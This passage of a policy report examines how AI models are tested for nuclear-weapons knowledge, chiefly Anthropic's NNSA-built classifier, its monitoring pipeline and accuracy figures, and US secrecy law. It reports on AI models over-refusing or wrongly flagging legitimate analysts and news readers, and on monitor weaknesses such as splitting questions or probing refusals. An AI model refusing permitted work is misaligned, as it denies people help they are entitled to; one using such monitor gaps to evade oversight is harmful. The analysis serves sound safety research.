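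The company also gave o1 written tests. One had 87 multiple-choice questions on subjects including radiation exposure, the sabotage of power plants and enrichment technology. The questions required specialist knowledge and sometimes calculation, and the released version of o1 answered 70 percent correctly. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the questions for this test and for a second one on general nuclear knowledge, in which o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20 percent.

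A reader of the o1 system card knows who wrote the questions, what they covered and how the model scored. OpenAI can give its next model the same test and see whether the score rises. The NNSA may be able to do this with its own tests, but outsiders can't see how those scores change.

OpenAI's approach has a different weakness, because the company could not learn from its tests or specialists whether o1 was right where the public literature is silent or wrong. OpenAI published the subjects and scores, and an academic wrote the questions, so the tests almost certainly contained nothing secret. Some of the nine specialists may have known secret facts from earlier government work, but they could not lawfully have told OpenAI that an answer matched one. The score of 70 percent is also hard to interpret, because a model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to guide a long project,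 and the questions it missed may cover the steps that matter most.

A month later, the detail was already harder to find. In OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* from January 2025, the company's safety advisers gave the model a single rating of Medium for all CBRN risks, which a model could receive for its knowledge of biology alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats nuclear weapons as part of a CBRN category. OpenAI's published policy therefore covers nuclear risk, which Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026, but that does not mean anyone regularly tests OpenAI's models for it.

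The CBRN label causes similar confusion elsewhere. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compares what seven developers had published by July 2025. Under biological and chemical tests, it rates the level of detail as moderate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and notes that both companies call these tests "CBRN". A reader who sees only the label could easily assume that somebody had tested nuclear knowledge just as closely.

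Google and xAI could have their models judged against secret facts through their agreements with CAISI, but no such test is public.

### What would a clean or an alarming result show?

Khlaaf doubts both the classifier and the tests behind it. She argues that if Claude never learned sensitive nuclear data, probing it shows little about nuclear capability. Anthropic replies that the work prepares for future models. When it announced the classifier, it similarly said that as models become more capable, someone has to monitor whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge.

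If the NNSA reported that its testers had drawn nothing dangerous from Claude, the reason might be that the model lacked the knowledge, as Khlaaf suggests. The model might also have had the knowledge but refused to share it, in which case a more persistent user might still get it. Or the testers might have asked the wrong questions. Experts can rule out refusal as the explanation by testing a version without safeguards, as OpenAI's specialists did with o1, but the NNSA and Anthropic have not disclosed which version the agency used.

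A clean result would still be reassuring about the model the NNSA tested, because if specialists who already know the answers cannot get them out of Claude, a beginner will probably fail too. Khlaaf is right that we learn little from this about whether the questions were thorough, and we learn even less about the next model.

Such a result can go out of date quickly, as happened in biology. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, graders scored plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some written by people with access to Claude and others by people with only the internet. Claude Opus 4 raised the average score by a factor of 2.53, compared with 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from three months earlier. Anthropic had set a factor of 2.8 as the limit for acceptable risk, and it decided that Opus 4 was too close to this limit to rule out the need for stronger protections.

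As far as anyone knows, Anthropic did not give Opus 4 any secret biological data. A newer model can apparently be more useful to a weapons maker because it reasons better about public information, which supports Anthropic's case for testing early. Biology is an imperfect comparison for nuclear weapons, though, because biologists publish far more of their critical knowledge than weapons designers do.

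The history of nuclear secrecy also gives a reason to doubt that a model is harmless just because it wasn't trained on secret data. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, recalls John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used only public information to design a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government still made his work secret and banned its distribution. A model trained on the public internet might be able to do something similar. But nobody built Phillips's device, so his case is better evidence that public sources can lead to secret ideas than that they can lead to a working bomb.

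Anthropic's reply is therefore a good argument for repeating the tests on every important new model, but a weaker defence of any single round. A 2024 result for Claude 3 Sonnet is most useful as a baseline for later models.

If Claude had given an answer that matched a secret fact, the NNSA would have had to find out how this happened before it knew what to do. The model might have learned the fact from a leaked document on the internet, worked it out from public physics, or guessed it among many wrong answers. Anyone with a search engine could also find a leaked document, so the model might add little to the danger. If Claude had worked the fact out, it might be able to work out others, and Khlaaf's objection would be much weaker.

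The testers' expertise could lead them to overstate the danger. A weapons designer can pick the one correct answer out of ten, but a beginner may follow a wrong one. The biologists who red-teamed Opus 4.6 noticed that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. To measure the real danger, the NNSA would also have to give the task to people without weapons knowledge, some with Claude and some with only the internet, as Anthropic did in biology. Such a trial would be difficult to run because the volunteers might produce secret information they aren't cleared to hold.

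An alarming test result might never become public. The NNSA would probably keep the details secret, and it might warn Anthropic without saying exactly what the model had done. Since February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has contained no nuclear threshold for such a result to cross. The company could still train Claude to refuse more questions or tighten the classifier, but an arms control researcher would notice only that Claude had stopped answering some questions.

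## How was the nuclear classifier built, and what does 96% accuracy mean?

Anthropic has published more detail about how it built the classifier than about any of its other work with the NNSA. Its August 2025 account gives the main steps, a few test results and one example of a mistake. Most press reports gave only the 96 percent accuracy figure. That figure is correct, but it depends heavily on which conversations Anthropic included in the test, and an arms control researcher can't tell from it how often the classifier would flag her work.

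### From a list to a classifier

Anthropic started from the NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators. The agency controls who may read the list, but it isn't classified, so Anthropic's engineers can work with it on ordinary company computers.

This solved a practical problem, but it also limited what the NNSA could include. If the government keeps secret that a little-known technical detail matters in a weapon, the agency can't list that detail as an indicator, because doing so would reveal its importance to every reader of the list. It could list a broader subject instead, which would protect the secret but flag more legitimate conversations. Or it could leave the subject out, and the classifier might then miss some of the questions that worry weapons designers most. Outsiders cannot tell how often the agency faced this choice or what it decided.

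Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude. Engineers either give the model written instructions or train it further for the task. Anthropic has not said which method it used for the nuclear classifier. With written instructions, engineers could update the classifier soon after the NNSA revised its list. Further training takes longer, but the classifier may learn patterns that nobody wrote down.

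Anthropic also refers to the classifier's "scores", which suggests that it rates each conversation on a scale and flags those above a chosen cut-off. If so, the published results describe only one cut-off, and a lower one would catch more concerning conversations but also flag more benign ones.

To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used their comments to refine the classifier and repeated the process.

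The repetition probably improved the classifier, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. When engineers correct a system after each round and then test it on similar examples, they fit it to those examples, and it may do better on them than on new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by setting some examples aside until the end, but Anthropic does not mention doing so. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, while Anthropic describes only the testing. If Axios is right and the same prompts served both purposes, the classifier is probably less accurate than the published figures suggest.

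### Why the partners invented their test data

The NNSA had secret facts about weapons, Anthropic had real conversations with its users, and each could have used the other's data. The agency could not share its secrets, and an Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company protected users' privacy by generating prompts instead of using real ones.

Anthropic considered this gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project. Synthetic prompts avoided the problem because they contained no secrets and nobody's private questions.

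The drawback is that the test left out what each side was protecting. It presumably had no prompts that only someone with secret knowledge would recognise as dangerous. It also lacked the untidiness of real conversations, in which a student may start with homework, move on to the news and then ask about enrichment. Anthropic acknowledged that its test prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

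Anthropic nevertheless reported that the classifier worked well on real conversations. The NNSA apparently had to accept this without verifying it, and Anthropic had to accept the agency's reasons for the list in the same way.

### What happens to a flagged conversation

At first Anthropic ran the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic. The company has not said how large this part was or how it chose the conversations.

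The classifier labeled conversations in the monitored part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic reports that it wrongly flagged some of them after "recent events in the Middle East", probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The users were only discussing the news. For example, a user might have asked about a nuclear site that had been in the news and how close the country was to having a weapon.

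The flagged conversations then went through hierarchical summarization, a method Anthropic had developed to monitor Claude's use of computers. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how it works for that purpose. A language model condenses each exchange into a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites typical exchanges that staff can open and check.

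In the Middle East case, the extra context let the summarization step correctly identify the conversations as harmless. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier had flagged or how many the summarization step cleared. It is unclear whether staff read any of them, although the company's remark that it "ultimately determined" them to be benign suggests that somebody did.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of computer-use exchanges with the originals, and the staff found 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough. Anthropic has not published a similar check for nuclear conversations, which may be harder to summarize. A question about detecting a hidden enrichment plant uses most of the same words as one about hiding it, and a short summary could easily leave out that difference.

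Context may also help a specialist less than it helped people following the news. A news reader's other questions are probably ordinary, but an IAEA safeguards analyst might ask about enrichment, spent fuel and concealment every working day for months. Read together, her conversations could make her purpose obvious, or they could look like those of someone working for a weapons programme.

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches concerning conversations is that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own red-teamers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one, because the red-teamers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But deliberately concerning prompts are probably easier to spot than questions from a careful spy.

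Anthropic does not appear to have published a case of real nuclear misuse that the classifier caught. Its September 2026 threat report lists seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse over the previous months, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2026). There may have been no nuclear cases, or the company may have passed them to the authorities without publishing them.

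### Does a flag block the answer?

The classifier probably did not block answers, at least when Anthropic announced it. Semafor and Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, both wrote of blocking concerning conversations, but Anthropic does not mention stopping an answer in its own account.

Two details in that account also suggest that the classifier didn't block answers. Hierarchical summarization, as Anthropic uses it elsewhere, works on exchanges that have already taken place, so it can't prevent an answer. The red-teamers, whose job is to probe Claude's defenses, would also probably have noticed if a new filter had started cutting off its replies, though this evidence is weaker because Claude may have refused their prompts anyway.

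Anthropic says that when one of its classifiers detects a problem, the company can immediately add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in "a narrow set of cases", stop Claude from responding. It has not said whether a nuclear flag can lead to either of these steps, or to a warning or a closed account.

Part of the confusion may come from a different set of classifiers that do block answers. Anthropic introduced these "real-time classifier guards" with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The guards were part of protections that nominally covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic later wrote that biological weapons had been a major initial focus. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed the guards only under chemical and biological weapons.

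If Claude refuses an arms control researcher's question, the most likely reason is therefore the model's training, not the NNSA's list. But the classifier could still flag her messages without her knowing, and that could lead someone at Anthropic to read her conversations. This would matter if she were working on an unpublished finding or had promised to protect a source.

### Is the classifier still in use, and has anyone else adopted it?

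Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly since August 2025 whether the classifier is still running. Its *Risk Report* leaves out nuclear risk, as its scaling policy now does. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the classifier, because the company says that the report covers only its highest-priority threats and that its Safeguards team also works on others.

Users cannot tell whether the classifier covers their conversations, because they don't see the flags. Even a statement that it was "deployed" would leave open which conversations it covered, and the gaps can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Outsiders learned of this when Anthropic disclosed it that August.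 The biological filters were central to the company's safety policy, while it called the nuclear one experimental.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but no other developer appears to have announced doing so.

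Another member of the Frontier Model Forum may have adopted a similar classifier without announcing it. The Forum has a group working on nuclear risk, but its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says the group will publish material only after experts have reviewed it. The Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) mentioned classifiers as something developers "could" use and linked to Anthropic's work, but did not report that any other member was using one.

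The Forum's experts also gave other developers a reason not to hurry. They met in 2025 in a series of workshops that the Forum organized with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organization. The workshops dealt with the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, because weapons development is so hard to assess without secret information. The Forum concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, not the knowledge, so improving security at the facilities may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

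A developer persuaded by this argument might not want Anthropic's classifier. The NNSA's indicators are about developing weapons, so the classifier could well miss someone planning a theft. Copying it may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another company would need the NNSA's permission to use the list, and would need the agency's experts to check the results. If the classifier is a version of Claude, Anthropic would be unlikely to give it to a competitor, so each company would have to build its own.

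### What the test figures show

Anthropic reported that in the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and labeled none of the benign prompts as concerning. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, which press reports rounded to 96 percent.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. The classifier labeled 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign, so it missed about one in twenty concerning prompts. Axios first reported that it had labeled 5.2 percent of benign conversations as harmful, which would have meant that about one in twenty legitimate users got a flag. Axios later corrected the story.

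The three percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. The classifier made no mistakes on the benign prompts, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These errors were 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning. In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. This is consistent with the caption of Anthropic's chart, which says the classifier correctly classified all the benign exchanges and almost 95 percent of the concerning ones. These counts are approximate. A slightly larger test, with 12 misses among 231 concerning prompts and no errors among 85 benign ones, would match the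 published percentages exactly after rounding and would also fit FedScoop's "more than 300".

Testing with so many concerning prompts is a sensible way to look for misses, but it makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. A classifier that labeled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 percent on this test. With equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, Anthropic's classifier would have scored 97.4 percent without being any better.

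The test also had too few benign prompts to measure the false positive rate precisely. The classifier flagged none of the 81, but its true false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.7 percent, or one in 27. This upper limit comes from a statistical shortcut called the "rule of three". After *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. A classifier that flags 3.7 percent of benign conversations would have about a 5 percent chance (0.963^81) of getting through 81 of them without a mistake.

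The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so. With about 220 concerning prompts, a measured rate of 94.8 percent is consistent with a true rate of about 91 to 97 percent.

These ranges account only for chance. They hold only if real conversations resemble the test prompts, and Anthropic found that they often don't. The false positives during the Middle East news had already shown that the real rate was above zero.

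### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a very low false positive rate can produce many false flags if concerning conversations are rare. An invented example shows the effect. Imagine that users have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear matters, and that 100 of these are concerning. The classifier catches about 95 of the 100, as in Anthropic's test. The number of false flags depends on how it treats the other 999,900:

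| False positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

Anthropic's test was too small to show which row is closest to the truth. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent, the company would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors, but it had only roughly 80 benign prompts.

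With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong. The classifier would still be 99.9 percent accurate, because it would make only about 1,005 mistakes in a million conversations. A classifier that labeled every conversation benign would never flag anything, yet its accuracy would be even higher, at 99.99 percent.

A rate of 0.1 percent is not especially pessimistic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38 percent increase in refusals from a different system, which blocks harmful answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some of the added refusals may be correct. But if the nuclear classifier flagged 0.38 percent of the benign conversations in the example, about 3,800 would be falsely flagged.

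How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic makes this point about a newer version of its blocking system, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier can produce more false positives because its flags don't lead straight to refusals. Hierarchical summarization could provide a similar second check on flagged nuclear conversations. Suppose it cleared 95 percent of the 1,000 false flags and kept 95 percent of the true ones. Anthropic's staff would then have about 50 benign conversations and 90 concerning ones to review, which is manageable. If the company instead blocked every flagged conversation, it would refuse 1,000 legitimate users to stop 95 others.

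### What counts as a correct label?

These calculations assume that the test's labels were right. Accuracy here means agreement with labels that the NNSA approved. Suppose the agency considers it concerning to ask, in technical detail, how an inspector could confirm that a warhead is real. Flagging that question would count as a correct detection even if an arms control researcher had good reason to ask it, and the test would still show no false positives. The test could show whether Anthropic had followed the NNSA's judgement, but not whether that judgement was too broad.

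The test also didn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents. Claude might have refused a concerning prompt anyway, or the user might have found the same answer in a textbook or had no way to get fissile material. Khlaaf's criticism, which the AI Now Institute summarizes as "security theater", is strongest here, because a high detection rate doesn't show that there was much danger to detect. But a single missed conversation could matter more than all the others if it helped a government with a real weapons programme.

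Outside analysts need to know whether the benign prompts included technical questions about arms control or IAEA safeguards, but Anthropic has not said. It counted policy discussions as benign, and wrote that the results suggested the classifier would not flag educational, medical or research discussions. Arms control could come under policy or research. But a question about the history of a treaty is much easier to recognise as benign than a request to calculate how quickly an enrichment plant could produce material for a bomb. Anthropic describes its test prompts as clear examples, so they probably included few of the harder kind.

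Even if Anthropic did include such questions, it used too few benign prompts to show much about any one subject. If ten of them were about IAEA safeguards and the classifier got all ten right, it could still be flagging up to about 26 percent of similar questions. In real traffic, the classifier reportedly flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. That is a bad sign for open-source analysts, who would have been asking much more technical questions about the same events.

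## Is secret information the same as dangerous information?

NNSA staff, who approved the labels in the classifier's test, work under laws that divide nuclear information into secret and public. The agency could base refusals on what the law keeps secret or on what would help someone build a bomb. Under either standard, a model would refuse to provide a detailed weapon design. The two standards would give different results for much other information, including some facts that arms control analysts use all the time.

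Outsiders do not know how closely the NNSA's risk indicators follow the secrecy rules. The list of indicators isn't secret, but the people who wrote it presumably learned what is sensitive by working under those rules.

### What the law keeps secret

In 1946 Congress moved responsibility for atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information, as Arvin Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*. Congress called this protected information Restricted Data. The current definition, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has released or moved to another category.

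Information that fits the legal definition of Restricted Data is therefore secret from the start, and officials then decide what to release. With most other government secrets, an official first has to decide that the information needs protection. This is why people often call Restricted Data "born secret". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition stays secret until the director of the DOE's Office of Classification has ruled on it. That office is part of the department's environment, health, safety and security staff, not the NNSA, so the agency that advised Anthropic does not have the last word on what is secret.

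Restricted Data also never becomes public just because it is old. Other secrets can have a set release date, but a weapons report from the 1950s stays secret until an official decides to declassify it.

The rules are milder for information that private people produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make it secret, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, but the notice need not give any details. These rules would probably cover an answer that a commercial chatbot writes for a member of the public. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, and dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

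Three related categories cover information that is not, or is no longer, Restricted Data:

- **Formerly Restricted Data** mostly concerns the military use of weapons, such as how many warheads the country has. Despite its name, it is still secret. DOE and the Pentagon moved it out of Restricted Data so that the armed forces could handle it like other military secrets, and both must agree before anyone releases it.
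- **Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information** concerns other countries' nuclear programmes. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence moved it so that intelligence agencies could use it. An open-source analyst who studies a foreign plant from satellite images could arrive at one of these secrets without knowing it.
- **Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information** is not secret, but the government restricts who may see it. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, it covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, their security measures, and some weapons information that used to be Restricted Data.

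The director weighs seven considerations before making new information secret. Only two are about building a bomb: whether the information would significantly help a potential adversary's nuclear programme, and whether it would help terrorists. The director must also consider whether publication would expose American weapons to countermeasures or harm foreign relations, whether informed observers already know the information, and whether releasing it would benefit the public or save the government money. An official can therefore follow the rules and keep a fact secret without believing it would help anyone build a weapon.

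### When public facts add up to a secret

Someone can also create a secret by putting public facts together. The regulations describe two ways this can happen.

"Association" is when someone combines two or more public facts in a specific way that makes a secret statement. Suppose one public document names a weapons programme and another describes a new building at a laboratory. A sentence saying the building is for the programme could be secret, even though neither document is.

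"Compilation" is when an official makes a large collection of similar public items secret because of how its author selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. The collection contains no new facts, but it saves the reader the work of finding and sorting the items.

A language model is trained on a large amount of public writing about physics, engineering and history, and it can put into one answer what a researcher might need weeks to collect. A developer could therefore keep every secret document out of the training data, and the model could still produce secret information by combining public facts.

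But a compilation helps a bomb-maker only if its contents are well chosen, and public writing about nuclear weapons mixes facts with guesses and mistakes.

Compilation is hard to filter because users can ask ten harmless questions and combine the answers themselves. Anthropic's summarization step, which can cover many exchanges together, is more likely to detect this than a filter that checks one message at a time.

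Open-source analysts work in much the same way. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) combine government statements, budgets, treaty data, press reports and satellite images, and check each against the others. They estimate that the United States stores its nuclear weapons at 24 places in the United States and Europe. A filter designed to flag people who patiently collect and cross-check details about nuclear weapons could easily flag these analysts.

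### The rule against comment

Government experts could in principle help by pointing out which public claims are true, but the "no comment" rule forbids it. The Department of Energy's 2014 bulletin for staff and contractors, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature*, defines a comment broadly, as any activity that would allow someone without a clearance to locate secret information in published material, or to confirm that it is secret or accurate.

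Marking a passage in a published article can therefore count as a comment. Staff may collect books and articles on nuclear weapons or uranium centrifuges, but they may not make a collection of only publications that contain secrets. Someone who intentionally confirms a secret can face criminal penalties.

The department also warns its staff against using "no comment" selectively. If an official answers nine questions and declines the tenth, the listener learns that the tenth was about a secret. The department tells staff to decline the whole subject instead, with a sentence like "We do not comment on this type of information." Its examples are the explosive yields of weapons and stockpile locations, which also interest arms control analysts.

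A chatbot that refused only the questions the NNSA considered sensitive would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Someone could send it thousands of slightly different questions and record which ones it refused. The developer could make the refusals less informative by refusing whole subjects, as DOE staff do, but many more legitimate users would then go without answers. Or it could flag conversations without telling the user, as the nuclear classifier apparently did when Anthropic announced it. Avoiding informative refusals is a good reason to flag silently, though neither partner has given it.

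### Sorting topics by secrecy and by use

The regulations list areas that officials should presume to be secret and others that they should presume to be public, with exceptions. The table sorts some of these topics, along with the size of the stockpile, by whether they would help someone build a bomb. This sorting is a rough judgement, because the regulations do not rank topics in this way.

| | Useful to a bomb-maker | Little or no use to a bomb-maker |
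|---|---|---|
| Secret | Detailed weapon designs; how materials behave in a nuclear explosion; critical steps in producing nuclear material | Where the United States deploys particular weapons; special features of naval reactors; the size of the stockpile in some years |
| Public | Basic nuclear physics and chemistry; general descriptions of production processes; reprocessing of used reactor fuel | Dates and places of US nuclear tests; general effects of nuclear weapons; the size of the stockpile in other years |

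If secrecy alone decided what a chatbot refused to say, it would correctly refuse to give a detailed weapon design and correctly answer a question about the date of a nuclear test. But it would also refuse some questions about American deployments that are no help in building a bomb, and it would answer questions about reprocessing, because the department presumes most of that technology to be public. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, so a government that secretly wanted a bomb might well ask for help with it. If the NNSA's indicators cover reprocessing, the agency has gone beyond the secrecy rules, perhaps with good reason.

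The boundary should depend on how much the chatbot adds to what the user could already find and understand. A boundary based only on usefulness would not work either. Basic physics is useful to a bomb-maker, but students and reactor engineers need it too, and it is in every university library.

### The size of the stockpile

The number of American warheads has been secret and public by turns, although its usefulness to a bomb-maker has always been about zero.

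| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| December 1993 | Released the figures for the years before 1962 |
| May 2010 | Released the 2009 figure, 5,113 warheads, and the missing history |
| From 2019 | Stopped releasing new figures |
| October 2021 | Released figures up to September 2020, when there were 3,750 warheads |
| 2022 and 2023 | Withheld newer figures |
| July 2024 | Released figures up to September 2023, when there were 3,748 warheads |

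Published accounts disagree on some of these dates. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimated Global Nuclear Warhead Inventories, 2026* that the Biden administration restored the practice in 2020, but Biden didn't take office until January 2021. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives October 2021. It also confirms that the first release was in December 1993, though another account says 1994.

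Some of the changes happened within a single presidency. Obama's officials temporarily withheld the 2014 figure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*, and Biden's officials ended their own policy of openness and then restarted it.

Officials kept the number secret so that adversaries couldn't use it to plan a more precise attack on American nuclear forces, as the Taipei Times (2010) reported when Obama's administration released it. Knowing the number might matter to a Russian general, but it wouldn't help an engineer build a first bomb.

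Arms control negotiators, though, need the number to discuss limits on warheads, and American diplomats use it to press Russia and China to be more open. When US ambassador Bruce Turner spoke at a Conference on Disarmament session on nuclear transparency on 6 June 2023, he had to use the 2020 figure because DOE and the Pentagon refused that same day to release a newer one. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* argues that such refusals make the United States look hypocritical.

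The secrecy did not hide very much, since two outside estimates of the stockpile came within 2 percent of the official figures. In February 2009, before the government released the true figure of 5,113 warheads, two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists estimated 5,200. In 2024 the federation estimated 3,708, which was 40 below the official number.

The NNSA does not deserve all the blame for this. The size of the nuclear weapons stockpile is Formerly Restricted Data, so the Pentagon can block its release. When the Federation of American Scientists asked for the 2018 figure, DOE did not object but the Pentagon did. A Pentagon working group also refused to release the 2020 figure, according to the federation's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*. The NNSA announced the 2021 release on its website and called openness about stockpiles important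 for nonproliferation and disarmament.

No public evidence shows that the NNSA's indicators cover the stockpile. But a chatbot that followed the secrecy rules literally would have withheld the 2018 figure for years and then given it to anyone who asked, even though the risk had not changed.

### What cleared experts can add

The best case for letting the NNSA help set the boundary depends on what its experts know, not on what the law keeps secret.

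Suppose a chatbot finds three published explanations of the same technical problem. A physicist without a clearance might find all three plausible, but a weapons designer may know that two are wrong and that an answer identifying the third would save a weapons programme months of failed experiments. Because all three explanations are public, a simple search for secret material would not detect the danger.

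Experts also know where a weapons programme is likely to get stuck. It might find most of what it needs in public sources but lack one mundane piece of engineering. An AI company's staff could easily spend their time blocking textbook physics and overlook a dull question about manufacturing. People who have worked on the problem are much less likely to make that mistake.

This is a strong argument for consulting cleared experts, but not for refusing every question on a subject that the government keeps secret. If the NNSA uses its experts' knowledge well, its boundary should be stricter than the secrecy rules on some public subjects and looser on some secret ones. The published test results don't show whether the boundary differs in this way.

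### What else secrecy protects

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that there was never one essential secret of the bomb. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood this before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Knowledge of nuclear physics was spreading around the world. Some parts of a weapon were hard to design and make, but a determined state could learn how.

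The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Panda, citing the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein, adds that President Truman seems to have doubted that the bomb had spread until well after that. Soviet spies had helped, so the four-year gap doesn't reliably show how long secrecy can hold back a state that works alone. But governments have since relied more on controlling nuclear material, which is much harder to copy than an idea, than on guarding a secret.

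At the federation's meeting on AI and nuclear risk, for which Panda wrote his essay, several participants also argued that the government cannot rely on centralized secrecy to manage AI, because private companies build most of the advanced systems. An agency can therefore achieve only so much by keeping its own information secret, though it can still advise the companies.

After the Cold War, DOE reviewed how much it needed to hide. *Responsible Openness*, the report of a panel that advised the department in the 1990s, praised it for disclosing information about the stockpile, nuclear tests, releases into the environment and experiments that exposed people to radiation. Records of radiation experiments are very important to the people involved and to historians, but they would not help anyone build a bomb. The department was also finishing a review of its whole policy on nuclear secrecy.

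The present rules are more open than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Officials may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. The director cannot make new information secret if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be. Members of the public can propose that the department release something, and at least every five years the department must review its guides to what is secret.

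Even so, old information stays secret until an official decides to release it. A filter based on what the government has not yet released would therefore block some information only because its release was delayed, and some because officials wanted to protect diplomacy or military plans. An arms control researcher could then be refused an answer for reasons unrelated to the risk of someone building a bomb.

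Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WIRED he would like a clearer account of the risk Anthropic's classifier is meant to guard against. That risk affects which questions the classifier should block. If the partners are mainly worried about terrorists, they can probably allow questions about large enrichment plants, which a small group could not build. If they are worried about a government with its own engineers, those questions may be the most important to block, and may also be the ones an IAEA safeguards analyst is most likely to ask.

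The NNSA and Anthropic could probably answer Stephenson without revealing a secret. DOE already publishes a list of subjects it presumes to be secret, including critical steps in producing nuclear material, without describing the steps. The two partners could explain in similarly general terms whom they are worried about and which kinds of help they want to prevent.

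## What do outside analysts need from AI models, and are they refused?

Many questions that outside analysts might ask an AI model look like questions from a proliferator (a government or group trying to get nuclear weapons). For example, an inspector and a proliferator both want to know how much nuclear material could go missing before anyone noticed.

No published study appears to have measured how often AI models refuse these analysts. The closest evidence on nuclear topics comes from a large benchmark of policy questions, which the models almost never refused to answer. In tests on biology, some models refused most of what researchers asked. Neither the benchmark nor the biology tests covered the technical nuclear questions that outside analysts are most likely to have trouble getting answered.

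### Arms control: could anyone check the treaty?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. An arms control analyst assessing a proposed successor has to judge whether either side could cheat. If the proposal covers warheads in storage as well as those on missiles, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning the warhead's design. Scientists have published several methods for doing this.

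A model could compare these methods, check the analyst's arithmetic and suggest how a state might get around each one. The analyst needs those suggestions because an inspection that is easy to get around isn't worth negotiating for, but a government that planned to cheat would want them too.

She might also estimate how quickly a country could add warheads now that the limit has gone. She would combine public estimates of its plutonium and enriched uranium with what is known about its factories. A model could find the figures, convert the units and show which assumption affects the result most. One assumption is how much material a weapon needs, which would also be useful to a new weapons programme.

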